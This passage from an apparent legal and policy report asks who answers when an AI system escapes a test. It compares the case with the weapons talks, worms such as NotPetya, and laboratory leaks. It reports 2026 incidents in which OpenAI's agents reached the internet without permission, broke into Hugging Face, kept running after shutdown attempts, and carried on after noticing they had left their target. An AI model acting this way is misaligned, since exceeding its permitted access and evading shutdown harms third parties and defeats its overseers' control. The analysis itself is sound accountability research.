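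The 2026 incidents have not tested these arguments much. The accounts that OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic published describe dealings between companies, not a claim by one government against another. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so the largest incident gave no foreign government an obvious reason to complain on the victim's behalf. A government acting for a foreign company whose systems Anthropic's models had entered would have had to show that the United States had breached a duty of its own. Article 44 would usually also have required the company to try the American courts first, provided they offered an effective remedy.

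## Can responsibility be passed to the machine?

An AI agent has no duties under international law, so lawyers look to the people who built or ran it. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons have similarly adopted the principle that accountability cannot pass to a machine, and the United States, Russia and China all accept it. They wrote it for weapons, which an officer decides to use, but it is less clear who remains accountable when a system breaks out of a test.

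### The principle in the weapons talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They began holding informal meetings in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

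In April 2016, Human Rights Watch (2016) warned delegates of an "accountability gap" for autonomous weapons. A person who deliberately used such a weapon to commit a war crime could presumably face trial. But if the weapon unexpectedly did something unlawful, no human could be held directly responsible, and nobody can punish a machine.

Principle (b) in the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW's *Final report* (2019) requires humans to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It applies across a weapon's entire life cycle. PAX's *Convergence* (2019) records that the experts had already included this principle in a list of ten possible principles in 2018. In 2019 they added an eleventh, on how people and machines interact, and the treaty's members endorsed the whole list that November. Other principles call for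 accountability for developing and deploying weapons as well as using them, and for risk assessments during design and testing. Governments also agreed not to treat the technology as if it were human when they make policy.

Article 36 (2019), a British disarmament group, thought principle (b) arguably went without saying but was useful to affirm. It noted that even opponents of autonomous weapons inadvertently assign human duties to machines, for example when they object that a weapon could not apply the rule of proportionality, which binds the people who use the weapon.

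Principle (b) rules out holding the machine accountable, but it doesn't follow that there is always a human to hold accountable instead.

### What the later texts add

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the December 2025 negotiating draft from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, partly fills this gap. Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain accountable for their decisions. States must make sure that individuals answer for how they use these weapons, and must have a way to investigate incidents. They should also train operators and give them controls they can understand.

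The draft would also prohibit using a weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the laws of war require. Under it, states should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human involvement and that people can deactivate it in time. These rules protect civilians and preserve the control that makes it fair to hold a commander responsible. The *Statement on Box V* (2026) by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues that accountability means something only where people have meaningful control.

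The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told a later meeting that the report includes measures on responsibility and accountability. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the draft's requirements on testing and predictability essential. Turkey put on record its understanding that the agreed text creates no new legal obligations.

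On 21 November the treaty's 128 members gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, but postponed deciding whether it will be binding, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but the members decide by consensus, so a few can block an agreement. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty ban. Governments thus agree that people must remain accountable, but no treaty on autonomous weapons sets out how.

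### The responsibility gap

Philosophers were asking whether someone is always left to blame well before the talks began. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, the maker of a machine answers for defects and the operator answers for misuse, because between them they control what it does. A machine that learns can change its own rules of behavior while in use, so neither of them can fully predict it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

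1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Some autonomous machines will cause harm that nobody who made or used them could have foreseen or controlled.
3. It makes no sense to hold the machine itself responsible.
4. Therefore, for some of this harm, there is nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Matthias thought that society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap. Sparrow went further and concluded that using autonomous weapons is wrong, because an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes, and he argued that nobody could. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could choose wrongly, and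 the more freely it chooses, the less responsible they are for its choices, much as parents stop answering for children who have grown up. The commander ordered the mission but not the killing of those soldiers. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer.

### Who might answer after all

Many critics dispute the first premise. People often answer for outcomes they could not have foreseen in detail. A man who fires a rifle into a wood without looking is responsible if he hits a hiker, even though he did not know she was there. A commander who deploys a weapon knowing it sometimes attacks the wrong people is in much the same position.

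This reply works for reckless decisions, but less well if the commander had good evidence that the weapon would make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and it killed the wrong people anyway. In that case, the commander took a reasonable risk and had bad luck. People also die when a well-maintained car's brakes fail, and few philosophers would call that a responsibility gap. Sparrow can answer that the weapon, unlike the brakes, selects whom it kills. How much this difference matters depends on whether the machine's selection is really a choice or only looks like one.

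Military law offers another model, since commanders already lead soldiers who think for themselves. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. But this rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and most war crimes require an intent that a machine does not have in the legal sense. Governments could make commanders similarly responsible for what machines do, but they would need to write a new rule.

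Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that a weapon's creators and the military and civilian leaders in charge of it can share responsibility for what it does, because armies already distribute decisions in this way. On this view, Sparrow finds nobody to hold responsible because he looks for one person who bears all of the responsibility. The weakness is that each person's share may be small. A designer may have relied on the testers, and the testers on the operators' training, and each of them may have acted sensibly. The organization can still be at fault for how it combined their work, which is a reason to hold a company or an army responsible as well as its members.

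Another solution is to compensate victims without assigning blame. Strict liability does not depend on fault, so the first premise is no longer an obstacle. Compensation is often what victims need most, but John Danaher pointed out in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people who have suffered a serious wrong usually also want someone to blame, and may choose an unsuitable target if there is no suitable one.

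### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having had little real control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control room gave operators misleading information about a stuck valve. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions.

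A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits her description, though not perfectly. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame, since federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticized Uber's supervision of its drivers, and the company had the car's original emergency braking system switched off whenever its own software was driving.

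In OpenAI's case, the people most exposed to this kind of blame are probably the employees on call on 27 June. After a security alert, they advised that a run did not need to be stopped, which is an easy mistake to describe. The earlier decisions to test without filters for hacking and without monitoring the models' reasoning did more to make the break-in possible, but they are much harder to attribute to particular people. A rule that accountability must rest with a human could make this worse, because a company can satisfy it by naming a junior employee.

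Companies can also push responsibility onto their customers. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. The committee wanted responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. This is a better test than who was closest to the accident, and the two tests often identify different parties.

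### From a weapon to an escaped test

When a weapon kills the wrong people, the commander who chose to use it is an obvious candidate for responsibility. OpenAI's agents had designers, testers and managers, but none of these people launched an attack on Hugging Face or anything like it. So the 2019 principle does not fully carry over.

The claim that machines cannot be accountable still applies, since it does not depend on weapons. The reference to decisions on *use* fits poorly, because an escaped system may do damage before anyone has decided to use it for anything, and a test is supposed to inform that decision. The idea of a responsible chain of command fits only in part. Companies have managers, but a manager who approves a test does not usually have an officer's legal duty to answer for what subordinates do, let alone for what a model does.

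The remaining words, about the entire life cycle, extend responsibility for a weapon from the commander back to the people who built and tested it. For an escaped system, people may have made decisions only during building and testing, so assigning responsibility depends entirely on a clause that was originally a supplement. Unfortunately, governments removed design and development from the experts' text in September 2026. The 2019 version is therefore a better starting point for adapting the weapons principles to red lines on AI behavior.

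Responsibility for an escape would then fall on the people whose decisions allowed it. Whoever approved the test is responsible for running it without the usual safeguards, and the engineers are responsible for its containment. Those who receive an alert are responsible for how they respond, within the authority they have. Senior managers are responsible for whether there was any monitoring, and whether the staff on call had the time, information and power to stop a run. The company is responsible for how these parts worked together, and only the company is likely to be able to pay compensation. Each of these people is responsible for their own carelessness, if they were careless, but not for the break-in itself as a burglar would be.

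Whether people at OpenAI were responsible depends on what they could have known, and that changed quickly. In May 2026 it may have surprised everyone at the company that agents could reach the internet without permission. By 7 July, when cybersecurity tests resumed, the company had already seen them do it. Nobody could have predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face, but another escape was easy to foresee. The first premise of the gap argument requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not the specific target. So the gap was much narrower in July than in May.

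The gap in responsibility does not close completely. A developer could learn from every published incident, test carefully and still encounter behavior nobody had seen before. In that case there may be no one to blame, and only some form of liability without fault would make the developer pay.

### The argument over OpenAI's account

How a company describes an incident can reveal or obscure its own decisions. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) accused OpenAI of presenting a failure of control as a story about the power of its models. She was writing eight days after OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". In her reading, the company's apology also advertised its models by describing them as capable and persistent enough to fight their way out. She objected that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment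 and exposed another company to harm, and that talk of a rogue machine drew attention away from all three. She did not suggest that OpenAI had staged the break-in.

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) made a similar criticism of a United Nations panel, objecting that its definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models. Salvaggio found the same omission in several official definitions since 2019 and feared that policies based on them would also overlook these people. He acknowledged that the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm in one bullet point on page 38.

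Klonick thought that OpenAI's framing also led to the wrong laws. The day after the announcement, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to report safety incidents and be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. She saw a kill switch as a remedy for a machine that is too powerful. She preferred mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal testing, and liability for harm to third parties. She noted that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover what laboratories do with models internally.

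Her main point holds up well. OpenAI did not hide the human decisions, since it had disclosed that it lowered the models' guardrails for the test, but what it later revealed about May and June makes those decisions look worse than she knew. Her dismissal of the kill switch is less convincing. OpenAI was still finding a running version of the models on 29 July, the day her article appeared, so its ability to shut them down had also failed. A duty to build a working off switch would also fall on the company, much like the duties she recommends.

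### What a California court could decide

California had already legislated against blaming the machine in Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. If someone sued OpenAI in a California court over the break-in, the company could not escape liability by saying that its agents had acted on their own.

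However, AB 316 creates no new ground for a lawsuit, so a plaintiff still has to show negligence or some other wrong. Defendants can also present evidence about causation, about whether they could have foreseen the harm, and about the fault of others. OpenAI could therefore argue that nobody could have expected this attack, or point to the Hugging Face users who had left their credentials exposed online. The word "unprecedented" has some legal weight here, because a harm without precedent sounds like one that nobody could have foreseen. AB 316 rules out blaming the machine, as principle (b) does for weapons, but leaves open whether a particular human or company should take the blame.

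In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), an AFP report, the law professor Gabriel Weil observes that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face. American law generally holds employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. No such rule clearly covers AI agents, so a company could reduce its liability by giving a job to an agent instead of a person. Extending the rule to agents would remove this advantage without requiring anyone to pretend that the agent was responsible.

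A criminal case looks unlikely to succeed. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told AFP that prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness, which he described as going ahead while substantially certain that the crime would occur. A civil case has a lower burden of proof, but somebody has to bring it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that his company would not take legal action "at this time". Two days later he called for changes to American law to deal with such attacks. His restraint is understandable, since the two companies work in the same industry and he had publicly thanked OpenAI's team. But if victims do not sue, courts set no precedents and the threat of liability loses much of its force.

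In September a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and broke California law by failing to rein them in. Because the nonprofit is not the company that the agents attacked, it may first have to show that it is entitled to sue.

If a court reached the substance, much would depend on the word "knew". Some OpenAI staff had noticed unauthorized internet access weeks before the break-in, and American courts generally treat what employees learn on the job as known to the company. It is less clear that those employees understood what they had seen. Calo expects that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but that the next company could not, because proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

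## How have states treated malicious code that spread further than intended?

Computer worms are the nearest technical precedent for an escaped AI system. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, so the person who releases it soon loses control of it. Several worms have spread much further than their makers seem to have intended, and courts and governments have had to decide whether it mattered that the spread was unintended.

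### A student's mistake

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm to show how poor security was on the early internet. He wanted it to spread widely but quietly, without disturbing anyone's work. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in his case, *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), he badly underestimated how fast the worm would copy itself, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centers crashed. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The common estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

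The law punished anyone who intentionally gained access to certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, and that he had not meant to do any damage. The judges disagreed, because an earlier version of the law had included a mental requirement for both the access and the damage, and in 1986 Congress kept only the one for access. Congress had wanted to protect people who open someone else's files by accident, and Morris's access was not accidental. His sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine stood.

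Under this ruling, someone who breaks into a computer on purpose is responsible for whatever damage follows. Congress later graded the offense by whether the damage was intentional, reckless or neither, but the lesser grades still require intentional access. That requirement would probably protect the OpenAI staff who ran the July 2026 test, because they did not intend for their agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

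### Stuxnet and WannaCry

No court has ruled on Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010, after it had spread well beyond the plant. By the end of September it had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran, according to the security company Symantec in MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011). Most of the rest were in Indonesia and India. The worm is not known to have broken any machinery outside Iran, though its victims there had to remove it from their systems.

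Accounts differ on why Stuxnet spread. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) reported that participants in the operation blamed a programming error that let the worm out of Natanz. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five Iranian organizations that the attackers had targeted, and attributed the wider spread to the methods the worm used to travel. If Symantec is right, the spread looks less like an accident and more like a side effect that the makers could have foreseen. After learning that the worm had escaped, President Obama decided to speed up the attacks.

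Iran blamed the United States and Israel for Stuxnet. Neither has officially accepted responsibility, nobody has paid compensation, and no third country is known to have made a claim. Western governments did not condemn the worm's spread, which suggests that their later anger about reckless worms depended partly on who had released them.

WannaCry followed in May 2017. This ransomware, which locked victims' files and demanded money to release them, hit 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to WorldECR (2020), a journal on trade controls. In England it disrupted about a third of the public hospital trusts and led them to cancel thousands of appointments. The attackers collected only about $140,000, and their arrangements for taking payments were so poor that some researchers suspected the worm had escaped before it was ready.

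In December 2017 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack, which a White House adviser called reckless. North Korea denied involvement and has paid no compensation. American prosecutors charged one North Korean programmer in 2018 and two more in 2021, but none has stood trial.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but its purpose was to paralyze Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. According to *Precursor Analysis* (2025) by CyOTE, an American program on the security of industrial systems, NotPetya reached at least 65 countries and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

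*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists the losses NotPetya caused at eight large companies outside Ukraine and Russia. The drug maker Merck lost about $670 million, FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The eight companies' customers, which the malware had not infected, lost another $7.3 billion because their suppliers had stopped working, four times what the eight companies themselves lost. A state that agreed to pay for unintended spread would have to settle whether it owed anything for these indirect losses.

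On 15 February 2018, Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya attack. Denmark, Canada, Australia and others joined them at about the same time. The British minister Lord Ahmad condemned the malware's "reckless release" in the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. The notice identified Ukrainian finance, energy and government as the primary targets and attributed the wider harm, which reached Russian firms, to the malware's "indiscriminate design". The White House also called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", Sobczak (2018) reported in *White House pins ‘reckless’ cyberattack on Russia*. Of these governments, only the United States promised consequences, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). A Kremlin spokesman dismissed the accusation as part of a "Russophobic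 campaign".

Russia's accusers did not have to show what it had wanted to happen abroad, because a release can be reckless whether or not the harm there was intended. Crosignani and colleagues write that the malware spread inadvertently, while others who have studied the attack suspect that the officers were happy to hurt any foreign company doing business in Ukraine.

The punishments came slowly. In March 2018 the American government sanctioned five organizations and 19 people. In its announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*, the U.S. Department of the Treasury called the Russian military "directly responsible" for NotPetya. But the sanctions also covered election interference and other hacking, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had already been under American sanctions since 2016.

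The European Union created a sanctions regime for cyberattacks in May 2019 and first used it in July 2020, according to EEAS's *EU imposes first ever cyber sanctions to protect itself from cyber-attacks* (2020). Those first sanctions targeted a GRU unit for NotPetya and a North Korean company, Chosun Expo, for supporting WannaCry.

In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of that unit, in a case that also covered attacks on Ukraine's power grid, a French election campaign and the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the charges include intentional damage to computers. One victim, a Pennsylvania hospital system, lost its main clinical systems for about a week. Prosecutors presumably do not need to prove that the officers knew of the hospital system, since the malware was built to destroy data wherever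 it ran. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the charges are unlikely to reach a jury.

Russia paid no compensation for the damage NotPetya caused. Merck and the food company Mondelez tried to recover their losses from insurers, who refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded warlike acts. Merck won in the New Jersey courts, and both companies eventually settled.

If the sanctions were meant to deter careless releases, they were a poor signal. They came between nine months and three years after the event and were combined with penalties for offenses Russia had plainly intended, so nobody can say how much of the punishment was for the spread alone.

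### "Knowingly" and "intentionally" in the UN norms

Governments could appeal to eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on them in a 2015 UN report (paragraph 13), and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them.

Under eight of the norms, states should cooperate on stability (a), consider the whole context before blaming anyone for an incident (b), help each other against criminals and terrorists (d), respect human rights online (e), protect their own critical infrastructure (g), answer requests for help (h), keep supply chains secure and stop malicious tools from spreading (i), and encourage people to report software flaws (j). The remaining three are prohibitions. Norm 13(k) protects computer emergency response teams, and the other two, 13(c) and 13(f), come closest to covering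 runaway code.

Under norm 13(c), states should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" involving information technology. The norm resembles the duty of due diligence but is not binding. A government that does not know that a worm or an AI agent is operating from its territory has not breached it. Strictly speaking, only states can commit internationally wrongful acts, so code that escaped from a private company might fall outside the norm even after the government found out.

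Under norm 13(f), a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity, contrary to its legal obligations, that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" the services that infrastructure provides to the public. NotPetya's attack on Ukrainian infrastructure clearly fits this description, but its effect on hospitals in Pennsylvania is a harder case. A state that disables a foreign hospital by accident has broken the norm if "intentionally" applies only to "damages", but not if it also applies to "impairs". Morris and his prosecutors disputed the reach of the same adverb before judges who could decide the question, but governments have no judges to decide it for 13(f). A state that merely funds a developer without knowing what the developer's system will do is outside the norm on either reading, because it has not knowingly supported the activity.

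In March 2021 a working group open to all UN members reaffirmed the norms, and in May experts from 25 countries added guidance on how to apply them. The experts said that a state should take reasonable and feasible steps to deal with wrongful activity on its territory once it becomes aware of the activity or another state notifies it in good faith. They did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks, and they added that a state is not responsible for an incident merely because it came from its networks. The guidance reduces the problem with "knowingly", because a victim can notify the state, and it helps to stop code that is already spreading. But the experts repeated the wording of 13(f) without settling which verb the intent requirement applies to.

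A second working group then met for four years. According to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*, states adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, and the main achievement was a permanent forum on cybersecurity. The report did not change the wording of the eleven norms. The forum, called the Global Mechanism, will hold annual plenary sessions and a review every five years. Its subjects include threats, norms and international law, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

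So far the Mechanism has mostly dealt with organizational matters. Global Partners Digital (2026) noted that a session in March 2026 produced no substantive outcomes and was not meant to, but warned that the need for consensus could paralyze the Mechanism. Russia pressed for binding agreements at the first full plenary in July, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian association for information security. Delegates discussed AI largely as something that helps attackers find weaknesses and work faster. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, also records a wish not to duplicate other UN talks on governing AI. Both the Mechanism and those other talks could easily fail to address an AI agent that attacks someone without orders.

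Two smaller groups will go into more detail, one of them on new technology and critical infrastructure. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled their first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026. The groups have little to build on, since only 37 states had published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace by October (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*).

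### Judging an operation by how it is built

Investigators can usually learn more about malicious code than about what its makers intended. This is one reason to judge a cyber operation by the care that went into it, as well as by its target and purpose.

*Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) makes the fullest case for judging espionage by how it is carried out. It compares two spying campaigns that came to light within months of each other. Russian hackers hid a backdoor, or secret entrance, in SolarWinds software that thousands of organizations used. They then disabled nearly all of the backdoors without using them and entered only the networks that interested them. Chinese hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software to put backdoors on every vulnerable server they could find, with passwords so easy to guess that ordinary criminals could use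 them too. Adams and colleagues consider the Russian operation somewhat responsible and the Chinese one reckless.

They propose that states should:

- test their tools thoroughly before using them;
- choose targets carefully and plan for collateral damage;
- keep away from sensitive devices, such as medical equipment, at every stage and not just as the final target;
- limit automation, so that a worm has clear boundaries and its operator can stop it at any time;
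- keep criminals out of the backdoors they create;
- put operators under political and technical oversight, with logs that others can review.

The argument for these rules is partly diplomatic. The United States could hardly ask Russia and China to give up a whole method of spying that it wants to keep for itself, but all three have some interest in avoiding accidents that might look like attacks. Victims can also check several of the rules, though not all, by examining the code and the trail it left. They can tell from the code that its makers left out a way of stopping it, but they can learn much less about whether a minister approved the operation or how anyone tested it. A government that wants to frighten its neighbors may see nothing wrong with a messy attack, and Adams and colleagues accept that their rules would not soon restrain blatantly dangerous behavior.

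Britain has adopted something similar for itself. In 2023 its National Cyber Force, run jointly by the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, published three principles. Its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated, meaning that officials answer for them under the law, aim them narrowly and assess their likely effects, including the risk of escalation. The Force contrasted this with the reckless and indiscriminate behavior of others. Nearly all of its operations are secret, so outsiders mostly cannot check whether it follows these principles.

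An older legal standard covers wartime. The *Tallinn Manual*, which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia, applies existing international law to cyber operations. In the second edition (2017), Rule 105 forbids means of cyber warfare that are indiscriminate by nature. This includes malware that cannot be aimed at a military objective, and malware that can be aimed but whose harmful effects will then spread uncontrollably to civilians. Because the test is about the nature of the weapon, it requires no proof that anyone intended to harm civilians. On the experts' reading, malware that spreads widely but harms only the enemy's military equipment does not violate the rule. Stuxnet would probably do well on that part of the test and NotPetya badly. The rule applies only in armed conflict, and the Manual is not a treaty.

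According to DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, there is still no commonly accepted standard for a responsible cyberattack. If governments adopted one, the limits on automation would carry over most directly to AI, since they resemble the campaigners' demand that people be able to shut a system down at once. In the essay, Adams and colleagues also wanted worms to detect where they were and avoid forbidden targets, and concluded that "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm". That conclusion now looks weaker, because in 2026 some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents recognized that they had left their assigned target and carried on anyway.

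### A deliberate release

The governments that condemned NotPetya did not need to prove that Russia wanted to stop ships in Rotterdam or vaccine production in New Jersey. Their response seems to be only a partial precedent for red lines on AI behavior. It shows that states will hold another state to account for consequences it may not have chosen, but the table shows that people had made many of the other decisions in each of the older cases.

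| | Did people intend to enter other people's computers? | Did they intend damage? | Did they intend such a wide spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Morris worm** | Yes | No | He wanted it to travel widely, but not to make so many copies |
| **Stuxnet** | Yes | Yes, at Natanz | Apparently not |
| **WannaCry** | Yes | Yes, to extort money | Unclear; it may have got out early |
| **NotPetya** | Yes | Yes, in Ukraine | Disputed |
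| **OpenAI's agents, July 2026** | No, only test machines | No | No |

The makers of all four worms intended to break into other people's computers. Calling them reckless meant that they had deliberately done something wrong and paid too little attention to how far their code would spread. The people running OpenAI's test may have been careless too, but they did not deliberately do anything wrong. A government that accused them of recklessness would have to base the accusation on the test itself, for example on the decision to resume after agents had already reached the internet without permission.

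NotPetya would be a strong precedent if a government sent an AI agent into a rival's network and the agent then disabled hospitals in other countries, because that harm would also have begun with a deliberate intrusion.

A closer parallel to an escape from a test may be the US National Security Agency's loss of a hacking tool that it had developed. The agency had not released the tool or wanted anyone else to have it, although it had chosen to build it and keep it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and both WannaCry and NotPetya later used it. Microsoft's president compared the loss to the theft of missiles from the American military, and President Putin blamed American intelligence for WannaCry. No government is known to have imposed sanctions on the United States or brought a legal claim over the loss. In November 2017, the White House published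 the rules American agencies use to decide whether to keep a software flaw secret or report it to the manufacturer.

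## What did governments do when pathogens escaped from laboratories?

A pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) escaping from a laboratory resembles an AI agent escaping from a test more closely than a computer worm does, because usually nobody meant to release the pathogen. Governments have responded to such accidents in very different ways. In 2007, one day after confirming an outbreak of disease, Britain identified the likely source as a laboratory site that it had licensed. The Soviet Union never admitted the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and a Russian president acknowledged it only in 1992.

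Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, counted 70 reported escapes between 1901 and 2024. Fifty-six of these led to infections in the wider community, and 29 led to deaths. The list can include only escapes that came to light, so it can't show how many governments have kept an escape secret.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores drifted out of Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent, according to Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001). People downwind began to fall ill two days later. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But officials blamed contaminated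 meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

In October 1979, a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany reported rumors of a germ accident. When the United States raised the matter in 1980, the Soviet news agency Tass replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying". Some Western scientists also doubted the American account. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, said in 1988 that the Soviet explanation, contaminated meat, was plausible.

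Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told President George Bush privately in February 1992 that a biological weapons facility had caused it. He said so publicly in May, 13 years after the leak. Foreign scientists could visit the city from that June. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out what had happened from interviews, gravestones, pathologists' notes and a list of the dead that the government had drawn up to compensate families.

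"The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979" lists 66 people who died and 11 who survived. The whereabouts of 66 of these 77 patients could be mapped, and 60 had been in a strip about four kilometers long, running south from the military facility. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April and seldom did so again that month.

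Sverdlovsk matters most for red lines because the accident exposed a deliberate breach of a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union had joined, bans the development and production of biological weapons. The Soviet government could not explain where the spores came from without also explaining why the army was producing them. Because the convention allows defensive research, the government could have admitted the leak and said the facility was doing vaccine work, but other governments would then have asked to see the laboratory. Officials at the facility did claim in the 1990s that it had been doing vaccine work, though they still denied any escape.

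The size of the leak became controversial for the same reason. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted research. American intelligence analysts thought it must have been pounds, which was too much for permitted research. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in an illegal state weapons program since the convention took effect. In 1998 a Russian general was still denying that the facility was to blame.

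### The influenza strain of 1977

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in northeastern China and soon spread around the world. It was mild and mainly affected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to it before. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, found only four differences among the 566 amino acids of one of its proteins. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, so someone had probably kept this one in a freezer.

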